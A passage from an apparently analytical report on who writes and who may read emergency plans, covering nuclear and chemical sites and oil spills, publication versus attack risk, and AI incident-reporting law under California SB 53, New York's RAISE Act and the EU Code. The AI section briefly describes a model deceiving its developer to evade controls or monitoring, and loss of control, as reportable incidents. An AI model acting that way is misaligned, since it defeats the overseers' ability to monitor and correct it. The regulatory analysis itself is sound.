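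The operator writes the plan for the station, while state and local governments write plans for the surrounding area. The main planning zone reaches about ten miles from a large reactor, and a second zone of about fifty miles covers contaminated food, milk and water. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) judges whether the off-site plans are adequate and whether the authorities could carry them out. The NRC judges the operator's plan, takes FEMA's findings into account, and makes the final decision. To get FEMA's formal approval, a state must take part in an exercise, and a public meeting must be held near the site before FEMA decides.

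This arrangement continues after the reactor starts up. State and local authorities normally take part in a full exercise with each station every two years, and operators reimburse FEMA for its work. If the NRC finds that preparations are no longer good enough and nobody corrects the problem within four months, it must decide whether to shut the reactor down.

An operator can therefore lose the use of its reactor because of a failure by the county. This gives the operator a strong reason to help the county by paying for sirens, radios and training, though it may seem unfair. The British operator has less reason to help, because its works can stay open while the council's plan is late. The American rules also gave local governments a new power to obstruct a reactor by declining to plan for it.

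### Shoreham

Suffolk County, New York, used that power against the Shoreham nuclear station on the north shore of Long Island. The island is long and narrow, so people living east of the station would have had to drive towards it to reach the mainland by road. In February 1983, after studying the problem, the county legislature concluded that no plan could protect residents and refused to adopt one. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

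The Long Island Lighting Company, which had built the station, wrote the off-site plan itself and assigned its own employees to direct traffic and run the evacuation. In 1985 a New York court ruled that the company had no legal authority to do this police work. The company's staff rehearsed the plan in February 1986 without the state or the county, and the NRC's licensing board later found that the exercise had revealed fundamental flaws in the plan.

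In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it would consider an operator's own off-site plan where state or local governments refused to take part. It would assume that in a real emergency officials would do their best to protect people and would generally follow the operator's plan. Critics thought it was absurd to rely on people to carry out a plan they had rejected and never practised. The NRC was surely right that officials would try to protect people even if they had opposed the plan, but sheriff's deputies who had never practised it might not know which junctions to close. President Reagan went further in November 1988 and ordered FEMA to help with planning, and with the response if necessary, where local governments would not.

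These changes came too late for Shoreham. In February 1989 the company agreed to hand the station over to the state for one dollar, in return for increases in electricity prices. The NRC granted a full-power licence that April, but the station, which had cost more than $5 billion, never sold electricity commercially. The new rules made more difference at Seabrook in New Hampshire. Massachusetts had refused to plan for its towns within ten miles of the reactor, so the operator wrote the plan itself, and the NRC licensed the station in 1990.

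Whether the area around Shoreham could be evacuated was a reasonable question for the county to ask, and nobody had settled it before construction began. The station's supporters saw the county's refusal as a veto on nuclear power, with roads as the pretext, and some residents who supported the refusal no doubt opposed the station for other reasons, including its cost. Even so, if an area cannot be evacuated, it is better to find that out from a map before construction than from a finished plan fifteen years later.

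Under rules the NRC adopted in 2023, the developer of a small or novel reactor can argue for a smaller planning zone. If the zone ends at the site boundary, the NRC does not require a special radiological plan beyond it. Britain has a similar exemption for chemical sites, and in both countries the neighbours depend on someone having calculated the danger correctly.

### Oil companies on their own

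After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which requires the owners of tankers, and of oil installations that could cause substantial harm, to plan for a worst-case spill. The operator must name someone with full authority to start the response, arrange for contractors and equipment, and submit the plan for federal approval. The Coast Guard reviews plans for ships, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, a successor to the agency that approved BP's plan, reviews plans for offshore wells. Offshore operators must exercise their whole plan at least once every three years.

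No local authority has to agree to the company's plan. The government writes its own plans for each stretch of coast, and a federal official directs the response to a major spill. But these plans don't replace the company's promise to supply enough boats, booms and skimmers for its own worst-case spill.

Federal approval is a limited check on an operator's plan. An operator can work for up to two years without approval if it has certified that it has the people and equipment to respond. In 2015 a federal appeals court, ruling on Shell's plans for drilling in the Arctic, accepted the regulator's view that it had to approve any plan that met the requirements listed in the Act. The regulator therefore has little room to refuse a plan because it doubts that the plan as a whole would work.

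By law, a company sued over a spill can't defend itself by showing that it followed an approved plan, and the federal government is not liable for damage arising from its own actions relating to the plan. These rules keep the operator responsible even when a regulator has approved its plan, but they also mean that the government owes no damages for approving a bad one. Approval can still have political consequences. Within weeks of the BP blowout, the Obama administration had begun to break up the agency that approved BP's plan.

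### Who holds the plan and who gets the blame

The choice of author also affects where a resident can go to ask for the plan.

| | Britain: divided duty | American reactors: joint approval | American oil: operator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the plan beyond the site | Council, or fire service in some areas | State and local governments | Operator |
| Approval before operation | None required for the council's plan | NRC decides, with advice from FEMA | Federal regulator, though work can start earlier |
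| Where a resident can ask for it | Council | State or local government, or FEMA | Federal regulator |
| Who can object to its release | Operator and emergency services; council decides | State, operator and federal agencies, depending on who holds the copy | Operator; regulator decides |
| If nobody writes it | Site can stay open | Reactor may not get or keep its licence | Operator may not handle oil |
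| Who answers for a bad plan | Council for the plan, operator for the information | Operator through its licence, officials to voters | Operator, through fines and damages |

The off-site plan is easier to get when a public body writes it, because freedom-of-information law normally covers public bodies but not private companies. If the Kelderby council writes the plan, a parent can ask the council for it and appeal if it refuses. The company holds the on-site plan and has no general duty to show it to her, though she could ask the regulator for any part it holds. If the company writes the off-site plan too, she depends on the regulator having a copy, and American agencies usually have to consult a company before releasing material it has marked confidential. Public authorship doesn't guarantee openness, though, as the secrecy over the plans for the border dams showed.

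Blame is harder to assign when a plan has two authors. Suppose gas reaches the school at Kelderby before the coaches do. The council might point out that the company had estimated half an hour for the gas to arrive, the company might reply that the council had assumed the coaches would take twenty minutes, and both could be right. An inquiry could resolve this if each plan recorded who had supplied each figure and when, which would be easy to require.

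### The case for making the operator responsible

The operator is best able to reduce the danger, so advocates of operator responsibility want it to bear the whole burden of planning for an accident, including the embarrassment if no plan will work. A works manager who had to find forty coaches for an evacuation might decide it was cheaper to keep less chlorine. If the council has to find them, he may never hear how difficult it was. Charging the operator for the council's time helps only a little, because the charge covers the planning and would not reflect the harm an accident could do.

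Having a single author also avoids delays while one organisation waits for information from another. The European figures show that public authorities can neglect a duty to plan for years, while a company that needs a plan to operate will usually produce something. But it may produce the cheapest plan the regulator will accept, and BP's plan did satisfy the rules.

### The case for making the public authority responsible

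The strongest argument for having a public authority write the plan is that only public authorities can do much of what it calls for. The Long Island company had the staff and the money, but a court would not let it direct traffic. Oil companies can plan largely by themselves because most of their response work is at sea, with boats they can hire. Chlorine and radiation reach people in their homes, and protecting those people requires the police.

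The operator is also a poor judge of how far the danger extends. A larger zone involves more residents in the debate, requires more sirens and makes the site look more dangerous, so the company has reasons to prefer optimistic assumptions. A council has its own biases, especially if the works is the largest employer in town, but its councillors, unlike a works manager, can be voted out. A council can also plan for several sites together and notice when two of them are relying on the same coaches for an evacuation.

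On balance, the public authority should write the off-site plan for any hazard that could reach people's homes, and the operator should pay for it and be liable for the information it supplies. This assumes a public authority exists to do the job, which is not yet true for frontier AI. The main fault in the British version is that the site faces no consequences when the plan is missing. The government could fix this by making a tested off-site plan a condition of starting up, as the NRC in effect did for reactors.

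A council that disliked the works could then block it by writing nothing, as Suffolk County did. It would be reasonable to require the council either to produce a plan by the deadline or to publish its reasons for thinking none would work, and to let the regulator decide publicly between the council and the company. The regulator should hear this dispute before construction. At most sites no such dispute would arise, and the condition would only cause some delay. The Kelderby works would open in September or later instead of April, and its manager would probably start asking the council about the plan's progress in May.

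## Whether publication helps residents more than attackers

The case for publishing an emergency plan, whoever wrote it, depends partly on how much harm residents avoid because they, or someone acting for them, have read it, and how much more likely or severe an attack becomes because an attacker has read it. Both are hard to measure.

In 2000, the US government tried to compare how much publication helps residents with how much it helps attackers. The 1999 Act that restricted access to off-site consequence analyses also called for two studies, one of the extra risk from posting the analyses on the internet and one of the safety benefits of disclosing them. President Clinton assigned the first to the Department of Justice and the second to EPA. Neither agency was neutral, because EPA had planned to post the analyses and the Justice Department includes the FBI, which had opposed posting them.

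### What the Justice Department concluded

The Department of Justice (2000) looked at trends in terrorism and the growing interest of terrorists and other criminals in weapons of mass destruction. It judged the risk that terrorists would try to cause an industrial chemical release to be "both real and credible". According to a summary by the Department of Justice and EPA, it reasoned that terrorists increasingly wanted mass casualties but found chemical weapons hard to make or buy, so blowing a hole in a tank near a city might look easier. Foreign armies and terrorist groups abroad had already caused releases with explosives. Nobody had yet done so in the United States, although police had caught domestic groups plotting it twice in the previous two years.

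The department then ranked the parts of an analysis by how much they would help an attacker. It put the distance the chemical could travel at the top, along with the number of residents within that distance, the schools and hospitals there, and any map. An attacker could use these to compare sites and pick the one where a release would do the most harm. Next came the name and quantity of the chemical, how fast it would escape, and what would have to break to release it. Information about safety equipment came last because attackers were unlikely to exploit it or could easily get it elsewhere.

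This ranking makes it hard to separate what residents need from what attackers want. Families first want to know whether the gas could reach their house, and the department thought that was the most dangerous information to post. Britain's Health and Safety Executive worried more about tank positions and staffing. The British agency was probably imagining an attacker who has already chosen a site and wants to know how to hit it, while the American department was probably imagining one who is searching through 15,000 sites for a target.

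The Justice Department accepted that some of this information was already public, but argued that only someone with technical knowledge could turn it into a list of targets. EPA agreed that most people would never do the necessary calculation, but added that a motivated and skilled person could do it "with relative ease". That weakens the security argument somewhat, since a terrorist planning to attack a chemical plant is presumably more motivated than a resident who wants to know about the risk.

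The summary does not quantify the risk before or after posting. The department showed how an attacker could use the data, which is a good reason for caution, but it did not show how often this was likely to happen.

### Looking for an attack that used a plan

Nobody seems to have documented an attack on a chemical site in which the attacker used a published emergency plan or consequence analysis. The plotters police caught before 2000 could hardly have used EPA's database, because companies did not have to file their first plans until June 1999 and EPA never posted the consequence analyses.

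The best later evidence is a 2021 database by Iaiani and colleagues of 84 reported intentional incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries. EPA cites it in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to change its chemical safety rules. Leaving aside transport and pipelines, none of the incidents was a terrorist attack in North America after the 1970s. EPA also said it knew of no new data linking the publication of sensitive plan details to more crime or more deliberate releases.

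This record is reassuring about attacks in general, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of publication. For most of those decades, the details that the Justice Department considered most useful to attackers were not online, so the restrictions may partly explain the absence of attacks. Investigators might also never learn what an attacker had read. And attacks are so rare that publication could double their number without anyone noticing for a generation.

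### Whether disclosure changes what companies do

Publication could make people safer by embarrassing companies into preventing accidents, even if no resident changed her behaviour. When EPA wrote its accident prevention rule in 1996, it chose not to impose many specific safety measures, partly because it expected the public plans to put pressure on companies.

According to EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000), sites covered by the rule reported about 1,900 serious accidents in the five years from mid-1994. The accidents killed 33 people and injured 8,300, and 221,000 people were evacuated or told to shelter. Almost 80% of the accidents happened at sites that already had to follow a federal worker safety standard, which EPA took as a sign that more was needed.

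EPA had no evidence on the effects of publishing consequence analyses, because nobody had tried it, so it argued from the Toxics Release Inventory, the annual reports of routine pollution that companies must make under EPCRA. Reported releases had fallen by 43% since 1988 while industrial production rose by 28%. Campaigners and journalists had used the reports to rank and criticise companies, and bad press seemed to have led some plants to cut their pollution. EPA concluded that publishing the analyses would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents significantly, though it could not say by how much.

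The fall in pollution is weaker evidence than it looks. Every company in the programme had to report, so there was no similar group of unpublicised plants for comparison, and EPA acknowledged that other factors contributed. Safety improvements are also harder to show than cuts in routine pollution. A plant that emits less solvent can report a lower figure the next year and get credit for it, but a plant that improves its valves may have had no accidents before, so its record would not change.

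Such a trend can easily mislead, because accident numbers can fall a long way for reasons other than publicity. According to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*, reportable accidents at these sites fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. This 45% fall was slightly larger than the fall in pollution, and it happened before EPA put any of the plans in a public online tool. The figures do not prove that publicity is useless, though, because a private right-to-know website did carry plan data.

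EPA has also cited two studies in which property prices changed when people learned what chemicals a nearby site held. This is evidence that people pay attention to the information, but a lower house price doesn't make the buyer safer.

### Whether residents use what they are told

People rarely ask for information they have to request on paper. In 2000, about 560,000 sites were reporting their chemicals to some 3,200 local committees, and the public asked those committees for the location and identity of the chemicals about 3,500 times a year, or roughly once per committee. Very few people attended the public meetings that the 1999 Act required, even where companies had sent individual invitations.

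EPA found more interest where the information was easier to reach and understand. Scorecard, a campaign group's website, used the pollution reports to rank each plant by county, state and nation, and explained the chemicals' health effects. It had more than half a million page views a month, while another site with the raw data had 240,000 searches a year. Page views and searches are different measures, and page views don't show whether people know where to shelter, but the difference is large enough to matter. Companies that set up a stall in a shopping mall also drew more interest than those that held meetings.

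Some research has examined whether advance information prepares people for an emergency. In its 2026 proposal, EPA cites a 2020 review by Carter, Drury and Amlôt of material meant to prepare the public for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, and a 2025 update by Boyce, Symons and colleagues that has not yet been published in a journal. According to EPA, the update found that any education before an incident improved people's knowledge and their intention to act, and that more intensive training worked better. EPA does not give sample sizes or effect sizes.

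People who say they intend to stay indoors may not do so when the siren is sounding and their children are at school. The research also covers leaflets, lessons and training, which are very different from a 200-page plan on a council's website. It supports giving residents clear safety information, which hardly anyone opposes, but it is weak evidence for publishing the rest of the plan.

### West and Crosby

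Two accidents in Texas show what can happen when people lack information about a site. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported on both.

On 17 April 2013 a fertiliser depot in the town of West caught fire. The ammonium nitrate stored there exploded about twenty minutes after the first report. Fifteen people died, twelve of them emergency responders, and more than 260 were injured. The board found that the firefighters had not realised the fertiliser could explode or planned for a fire at the depot.

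Publishing the company's risk management plan would not have helped the people who responded to the fire. The plan dealt with a release of ammonia gas and left out ammonium nitrate, which EPA's rules did not cover. The company had reported the ammonium nitrate to the state in its yearly chemical inventory, which residents could request, but the responders did not know what that information meant. A better plan and an hour of training would have helped them more than publication online. Wider readership might have helped over time, if someone had asked why the town had allowed a school and a nursing home so close to the depot.

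Federal investigators announced in 2016 that someone had deliberately set the 2013 fire that led to the fertilizer plant explosion in West, Texas. Some experts doubt this, and nobody has been convicted. If the investigators are right, the deadliest recent accident of this kind in the United States began as a crime, but there is no sign that the arsonist had read an emergency plan or needed one. Texas had already restricted public access in 2014, when its attorney general ruled that the state health department could withhold chemical inventories and suggested that people ask the companies what they stored.

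Arkema withheld information during an emergency at its plant in Crosby, near Houston. In August 2017, floods from Hurricane Harvey cut the power to the plant, which stored organic peroxides that break down and catch fire unless they stay cold. Workers moved the peroxides into refrigerated trailers, but the refrigeration failed too, and the trailers burned over several days. Officials had ordered more than 200 people within a mile and a half to leave but kept a highway through the area open for hurricane relief, and police officers drove into the fumes. Twenty-one people sought medical attention.

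Meanwhile, Arkema at first refused to publish a list of the chemicals on the site, citing security. That argument was weakest at the time because floodwater surrounded the plant and police had closed off most of the area. Residents could request the inventory under EPCRA, but officials had 45 days to reply. Still, the list would not have protected the police officers, who needed someone to close the road or tell them what was in the smoke. The evacuated families were safe because they followed an order, which they could do without knowing anything about the chemicals.

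Neither accident is good evidence for publishing whole plans. In both, responders needed to understand the hazard, and the official plans had not prepared them for it. EPA's risk management rules covered neither ammonium nitrate nor the peroxides, so a resident who had read every published plan would have learned about other hazards instead.

### California's flood maps

In February 2017, water damaged both spillways at California's Oroville Dam, and officials ordered more than 180,000 people downstream to leave. Later that year, the state legislature required owners of state-supervised dams, except those whose failure would do little harm, to map the area that would flood if the dam failed and to write an emergency plan. The state's Department of Water Resources publishes the approved maps online.

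Federal agencies had long withheld such maps for fear of terrorism. No attack is known to have followed publication in California. That doesn't prove much, because a few years without an attack on a dam would be likely whether or not the maps were public. California's decision may be more instructive, since a state with a great deal to lose considered the same danger and decided that people should be able to find out whether they live in the path of the water.

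### EPA's online data tool

EPA has changed its policy on disclosing safety information about chemical sites under almost every new president. In January 2017 it required companies to give this information to anyone who asked. It withdrew the requirement in December 2019, saying it had given too little weight to security, and cited the Justice Department's nineteen-year-old study. Its main worry was that someone could combine separate public facts to find a site's weaknesses.

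In March 2024 EPA restored companies' duty to provide information on request, but only to people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a site. EPA chose six miles because 90% of the worst-case distances for toxic chemicals fall within it. Companies would also have to keep a record for five years of who had asked.

EPA opened a public website at about the same time, on 1 March 2024 according to the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025). The website left out the off-site consequence analyses, but EPA told people in *Accessing RMP Data* that they could use it to look up hazards such as the names of the chemicals at a facility. In a March 2025 EPA announcement, the agency's new head, Lee Zeldin, said that the 2024 rule had "ignored recommendations from national security experts" and made facilities more vulnerable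 to attack. EPA shut the website down late on a Friday the following month, according to The Lever's *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark*.

By then other people had copies. EDGI, a group that preserves environmental data, had taken plans from EPA's website in late 2024, and its *Risk Management Plans* is a searchable archive of them. The Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource* explains that campaigners have also published a map showing how close the sites are to schools and hospitals. An attacker can therefore still find much of what EPA withdrew, and is more likely than a parent to look for it. The copies will also stay useful to an attacker for longer, because a chlorine tank will probably be in the same place in 2030, while the emergency co-ordinator's telephone number may no longer work.

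EPA's withdrawal may do more to protect newer plans and new sites than plans that had already been online for a year, because EPA could not undo their release. The difficulty of undoing a release is a good reason to think carefully before publishing, but not to take down plans that thousands of people could already have copied.

On 24 February 2026, EPA proposed a compromise. It would permanently restore the website, listing each facility's chemicals, safety data sheets, accident history, emergency contacts and planned exercises, but it would remove the map and let people search only by county or facility name. Companies would no longer have to answer requests themselves, which EPA expects to save them $12.7 million a year. EPA also asked for views on closing the website permanently.

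Removing the map seems to protect very little. Anyone willing to plan an attack could copy a county's sites into an ordinary online map in an afternoon. A resident who doesn't know about a hazardous site nearby is much less likely to do this, although she could still learn that the site exists through the county search.

EPA took comments until 11 May 2026. In January, Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* had reported that EPA expected to issue a final rule late in the year. At the end of August, EPA's main page on the subject, *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*, still announced only the proposal. The website was offline, and EPA said it would give news after reviewing the comments. According to a later Mondaq alert, companies will have to start answering their neighbours' requests on 10 May 2027 unless EPA changes the 2024 rule.

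### A break-even calculation

A rough calculation can show how much publication could raise the risk of attack before it did more harm than good. All the figures for Kelderby are invented.

Suppose the chlorine works has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that sends gas into the town. The gas would reach 2,000 people and seriously injure 100 of them. If the council published the plan, some residents would act more sensibly and 10 of those 100 would escape injury. An attacker could choose when to release the gas and empty a whole tank, so suppose an attack would injure 300.

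Publication would then prevent 10 injuries in an accident that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, which averages 0.01 injuries a year. Against that, it would cause 300 injuries multiplied by whatever it added to the yearly chance of a successful attack. The two sides balance when the added chance is 0.01 divided by 300, or 1 in 30,000 a year. In general:

*break-even added attack chance = yearly accident chance × share of harm avoided ÷ how many times worse an attack would be*

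For Kelderby that is 1/1,000 × 10% ÷ 3. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the invented figures | Added yearly attack chance at which publication stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 30,000 |
| Gas reaches 20,000 people instead of 2,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Accident chance is 1 in 100 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Publication avoids 1% of the harm instead of 10% | 1 in 300,000 |
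| An attack is 30 times worse than an accident instead of 3 | 1 in 300,000 |

A larger population near a site increases the potential harm from both accidents and attacks, so population size does not affect whether publication helps residents more than attackers. Campaign groups wrote, in comments that Earthjustice published, that more than 177 million Americans live in the worst-case zone of at least one chemical site. Supporters and opponents of publication could both use that figure to argue their case.

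Whether publication helps residents more than attackers depends mainly on how much it raises the chance of an attack. Nobody has measured that increase, which could be zero or far above the break-even point, where the expected harm from added attacks equals the expected benefit to residents. The chance of an accident is less uncertain because accident records put rough limits on it.

The history of attacks allows a guess at the size of the risk. If about 15,000 American sites operated for the forty years after 1980 without a successful terrorist attack, the record covers 600,000 site-years. A standard rule of thumb for events that have never happened is to divide three by the number of trials, which puts the yearly chance for an average site below about 1 in 200,000. To outweigh the benefit in the first row, publication would have to add more than six times that much, which seems unlikely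 for a works like Kelderby's. In the last two rows, the break-even figure is lower than 1 in 200,000, so even a modest increase could outweigh the benefit.

It may also be wrong to consider an average site. The Justice Department feared that a national database would give terrorists "one-stop shopping" for the site where an attack would kill the most people. In the calculation, such a database makes an attack worse as well as more likely. It could even make Kelderby slightly safer by directing the attacker to a larger tank in a larger city. A council that publishes one plan adds less to this danger than a government that publishes a ranking of every site.

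The calculation leaves out some benefits of publication. Residents who know to shut their windows would also be safer in an attack. If bad publicity led the works to keep half as much chlorine, both an accident and an attack would do less damage. However, many people would consider 300 injuries in a deliberate attack worse than 300 in accidents spread over centuries, and a government may reasonably agree.

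Comparing the harm avoided with the added risk of an attack is more useful for each detail than for the whole plan. Telling residents what the siren means might avoid a large share of the harm and would hardly help an attacker. Publishing the tank's position in the yard would avoid almost no harm, so even a tiny added chance of an attack would outweigh the benefit. The map of where the gas could go is harder to judge, because it is useful to both residents and attackers. At Kelderby the council should probably publish it, since the works is an unlikely target and the school is 400 metres away.

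## What the law requires AI developers to disclose about incident response

None of the rules in the table requires an AI developer to publish its incident response plan, the procedure its own staff would follow. California requires the largest developers to publish a document that includes a passage on responding to incidents. Under the European Union's code, developers give a regulator the whole document and publish at most a summary. Congress opened local chemical plans to the public after the deaths at Bhopal, but lawmakers have had no accident on that scale to guide them on frontier AI, and they disagree about who should read a developer's plans.

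| | Legal force | What the plan must cover | Who can read it, and what may be missing | How fast to report an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | The developer's approach to ten subjects, including its response to critical safety incidents | Anyone; the developer may redact secrets and security details but must give a reason | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
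| New York, RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Anyone | 72 hours |
| EU, Code of Practice | Voluntary way of meeting a legal duty | Levels of risk, safety measures and the points at which to test again | The EU's AI Office in full; the public may get a summary | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| US federal practices | Voluntary | Planned responses to defined scenarios | The developer, and any outside auditors it brings in | Whatever other laws require, then voluntary notice to two agencies |
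| China, emergency guidelines | Guidance | Preparation, monitoring, response and recovery | The company that provides the service | Separate regulations require reports; the guidelines set four levels of severity |

### California's published framework

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it.

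*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, lists ten subjects for the framework. Most concern prevention, such as how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and protects an unreleased model from theft. One is "Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The company must describe its approach to this, but the law does not say what the description must contain.

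British law requires much more of a chemical site. The on-site plan for the Kelderby works must name who can start the emergency procedures and describe what staff will do in each foreseeable major accident. If the works only had to describe its approach, it could write that it keeps a trained response team and refers serious leaks to senior managers. That statement might be true, but it would be of very little use to an inspector.

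A developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so readers could see if a company had weakened its passage on incidents and how it explained the change. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether the company follows its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million, according to a comparison of Chinese, European and American rules (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

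These rules give companies a reason to be vague. A company that promises to rehearse its response to a loss of control every three months breaks the law if it misses a rehearsal, because the law requires it to follow its own framework. Missing one rehearsal probably would not break a promise to hold "regular exercises", so a company lawyer would choose that wording.

### The proposal to disclose shutdown ability

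The July 2025 version of the bill was more specific. It would have required developers to describe the steps they would take in a critical safety incident, including whom they would notify and when. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed also requiring developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control during such an incident. The proposal would not have required them to have that ability, although an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have done so before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

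The enacted law dropped the shutdown disclosure, which none of its ten subjects mentions. It also dropped the requirement to say whom the developer would notify and when. Developers can still disclose this information voluntarily.

Both losses seem a pity. An outsider would want to know, among the first things, whether a company can switch off its own model, and a yes or no would be of little use to an attacker. A detailed account of the mechanism would be more sensitive, but the committee had not asked for one.

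Another disclosure became confidential before the bill passed. The bill's July version required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Under the enacted law, large developers instead send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The Office must restrict access to staff who need to know.

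### Redaction and the level of detail

A developer may redact its framework where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

This arrangement has much in common with proposals to give different readers different versions, because each redaction comes with a reason. But the company decides what to redact, whereas a public authority decides what to withhold from a British off-site plan. The law also doesn't require the company to send the redacted passages to the state. California's officials therefore start with the same redacted framework as everyone else, although the attorney general could presumably obtain the rest in a lawsuit. Readers have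 no procedure for challenging a redaction, although Americans have one for challenging a chemical company that withholds the name of a substance.

Redaction may not matter much in practice, since a company can leave operational details out of the framework instead of redacting them. Readers could learn less from a short framework with no redactions than from a long one with several.

California has yet to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years, along with which companies to cover and how to sort through information about incidents. Under SB 53, as the study describes it, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify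 the companies' claims. Several contributors have since changed jobs, including one who now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another who works for Anthropic, which has to file them.

Officials can't verify a promise to respond "appropriately", so disclosures need detail. But AI changes quickly, and a framework that names particular tools or teams could be out of date within months. For incident response, the July 2025 wording would be a reasonable minimum. The authorities a company would notify, and how soon, are unlikely to change with every new model, and publishing them would reveal almost nothing sensitive.

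### What California wants to hear after an incident

The duty to report incidents is separate from the duty to publish a framework, and it applies to smaller frontier developers as well as large ones. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and death or bodily injury results.
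- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for certain dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.
- A loss of control causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

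The July 2025 definition was broader. It included theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, and a loss of control that only damaged property. The enacted version leaves out much that a regulator might want to know. Under SB 53, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights if the thief has not yet used them to hurt anyone. It also does not have to report that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) broke into another company's computers, unless the break-in also meets one of the four definitions.

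A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Twenty-four hours is a long time in an emergency, and a call about the chlorine at Kelderby would have been of little use to the fire service if it had come the following night.

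The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law does not require the company to report what it did to contain the incident or whether it followed its framework, so the state could receive a complete report without learning whether the plan worked.

Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office is only required to review reports from developers. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the Office and the attorney general can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after considering the risks.

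From 1 January 2027, the Office must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets or security. Few companies train models this large, so readers might easily guess which company an incident involved, and the Office may therefore describe incidents very briefly.

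### New York, Illinois and federal pre-emption

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, will also require large developers to publish and follow frameworks. Zhang and colleagues found its text nearly identical to that of California's SB 53 but stricter in places. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. Ziosi says SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in an Illinois bill, SB 315.

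A company that operates across the country will have several deadlines for the same event. If a developer discovers on a Monday morning in 2027 that it lost control of a model over the weekend and that someone was injured, though nobody is still in danger, it has until Thursday morning to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. It could hardly justify telling New York on Thursday and making California wait, so New York's deadline may become the normal one.

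Federal law could override state AI laws. President Trump issued an executive order against them in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues point out that overriding them would generally take an act of Congress. In November 2026, Ziosi still described California's law as one the state was putting into effect, and hoped the results would inform federal policy.

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standards instead, but breaks state law if it does not meet them. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable if it were strict enough. The option covers only incident reporting, so the developer would still have to publish its framework.

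### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents without undue delay. They can demonstrate compliance by following the July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that do not sign the code must demonstrate compliance another way.

The Code's safety and security chapter calls for each developer to write a framework before it puts a model on the market. According to Zhang and colleagues, the framework divides risks into tiers by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be beyond what existing models can do. It also sets "trigger points" for further tests. Developers estimate when they might pass the highest tier, so that the authorities can plan ahead. This information resembles what the Kelderby works sends the council for the off-site plan, but under the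 Code nobody is responsible for writing such a plan.

Under the Code, the developer gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, access to the unredacted framework within five business days of adopting it. The developer has to publish a summary only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove anything that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

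European officials therefore see more of a developer's framework than California officials do, though the public may see less of it in Europe than in California. The AI Office could compare the summary with the original and object if the summary was misleading. In California, nobody outside the company routinely has both the published version and the original. California's arrangement is better for researchers who want to compare companies, because every large developer must publish something.

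The deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm, and run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

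The Code allows ten days to report a death but only two to report a power cut. The shorter deadline seems reasonable because a failing power grid can go on causing harm, and other people may be able to limit it if they hear in time. The Code also covers a theft of model weights that has hurt nobody, which California's definition does not. It says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which might reassure a company whose lawyers would prefer not to report.

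Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends on how people use a system rather than how capable it is. The deadlines for these reports also range from 2 to 15 days.

### The American practices of October 2026

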